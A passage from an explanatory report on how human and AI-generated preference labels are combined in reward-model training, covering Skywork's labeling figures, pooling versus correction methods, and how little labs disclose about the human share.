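| Liu and colleagues at Skywork | Guide and check the judges | Automatic checking alone | Better |
| Xia and colleagues | Measure the judge's errors | Pooled labels | Better |

Only Lee, Banerjee, Miranda and their colleagues compared a combination of human and synthetic labels with human labels alone. Skywork could hardly have made that comparison, because paying people to label 26 million pairs would be too expensive. Its results show that human input improves an automatic labeling process, but they don't show whether adding an AI judge would do better than human labelers alone.

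The results are still compatible. In the pooled datasets, a human label counts the same as any other, so many cheap labels can outweigh it. In the other three methods, each human label has influence beyond its own pair because it helps the developer learn where the judge is right or wrong. Skywork's tests of public datasets fit this explanation. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9 on the benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

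No one has directly tested this explanation. To do so, researchers would apply pooling, routing and correction to a single set of pairs with both human and synthetic labels, using the same number of human labels for each method. People would then compare the resulting policies with each other and with a policy trained on the human labels alone. Until someone runs this test, developers have better reason to avoid simple pooling than to choose any particular alternative.

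### What developers disclose about the balance

Technical reports for the leading models, including Anthropic's documents from 2026, don't give the proportions of human and synthetic preference labels. Among open projects, Ai2 made the delta-learning pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning version without needing an annotator to choose between responses.

The clearest figures come from Skywork, though they are for reward models rather than a chat model. Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or at most 1.9% of the 26 million they kept. The true share is probably less than half a percent, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

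Even an exact percentage of human labels would not show how much influence people had. Skywork's human labels make up a tiny part of the data, but the reward model trained on them helped determine which of the other labels to keep. In *Constitutional AI*, people supplied over 40% of the comparisons but did not directly judge which responses were less harmful. To assess the human influence on a current model, outsiders would need to know which subjects people labelled and whether their labels trained the model directly or only helped to choose and check an AI judge.
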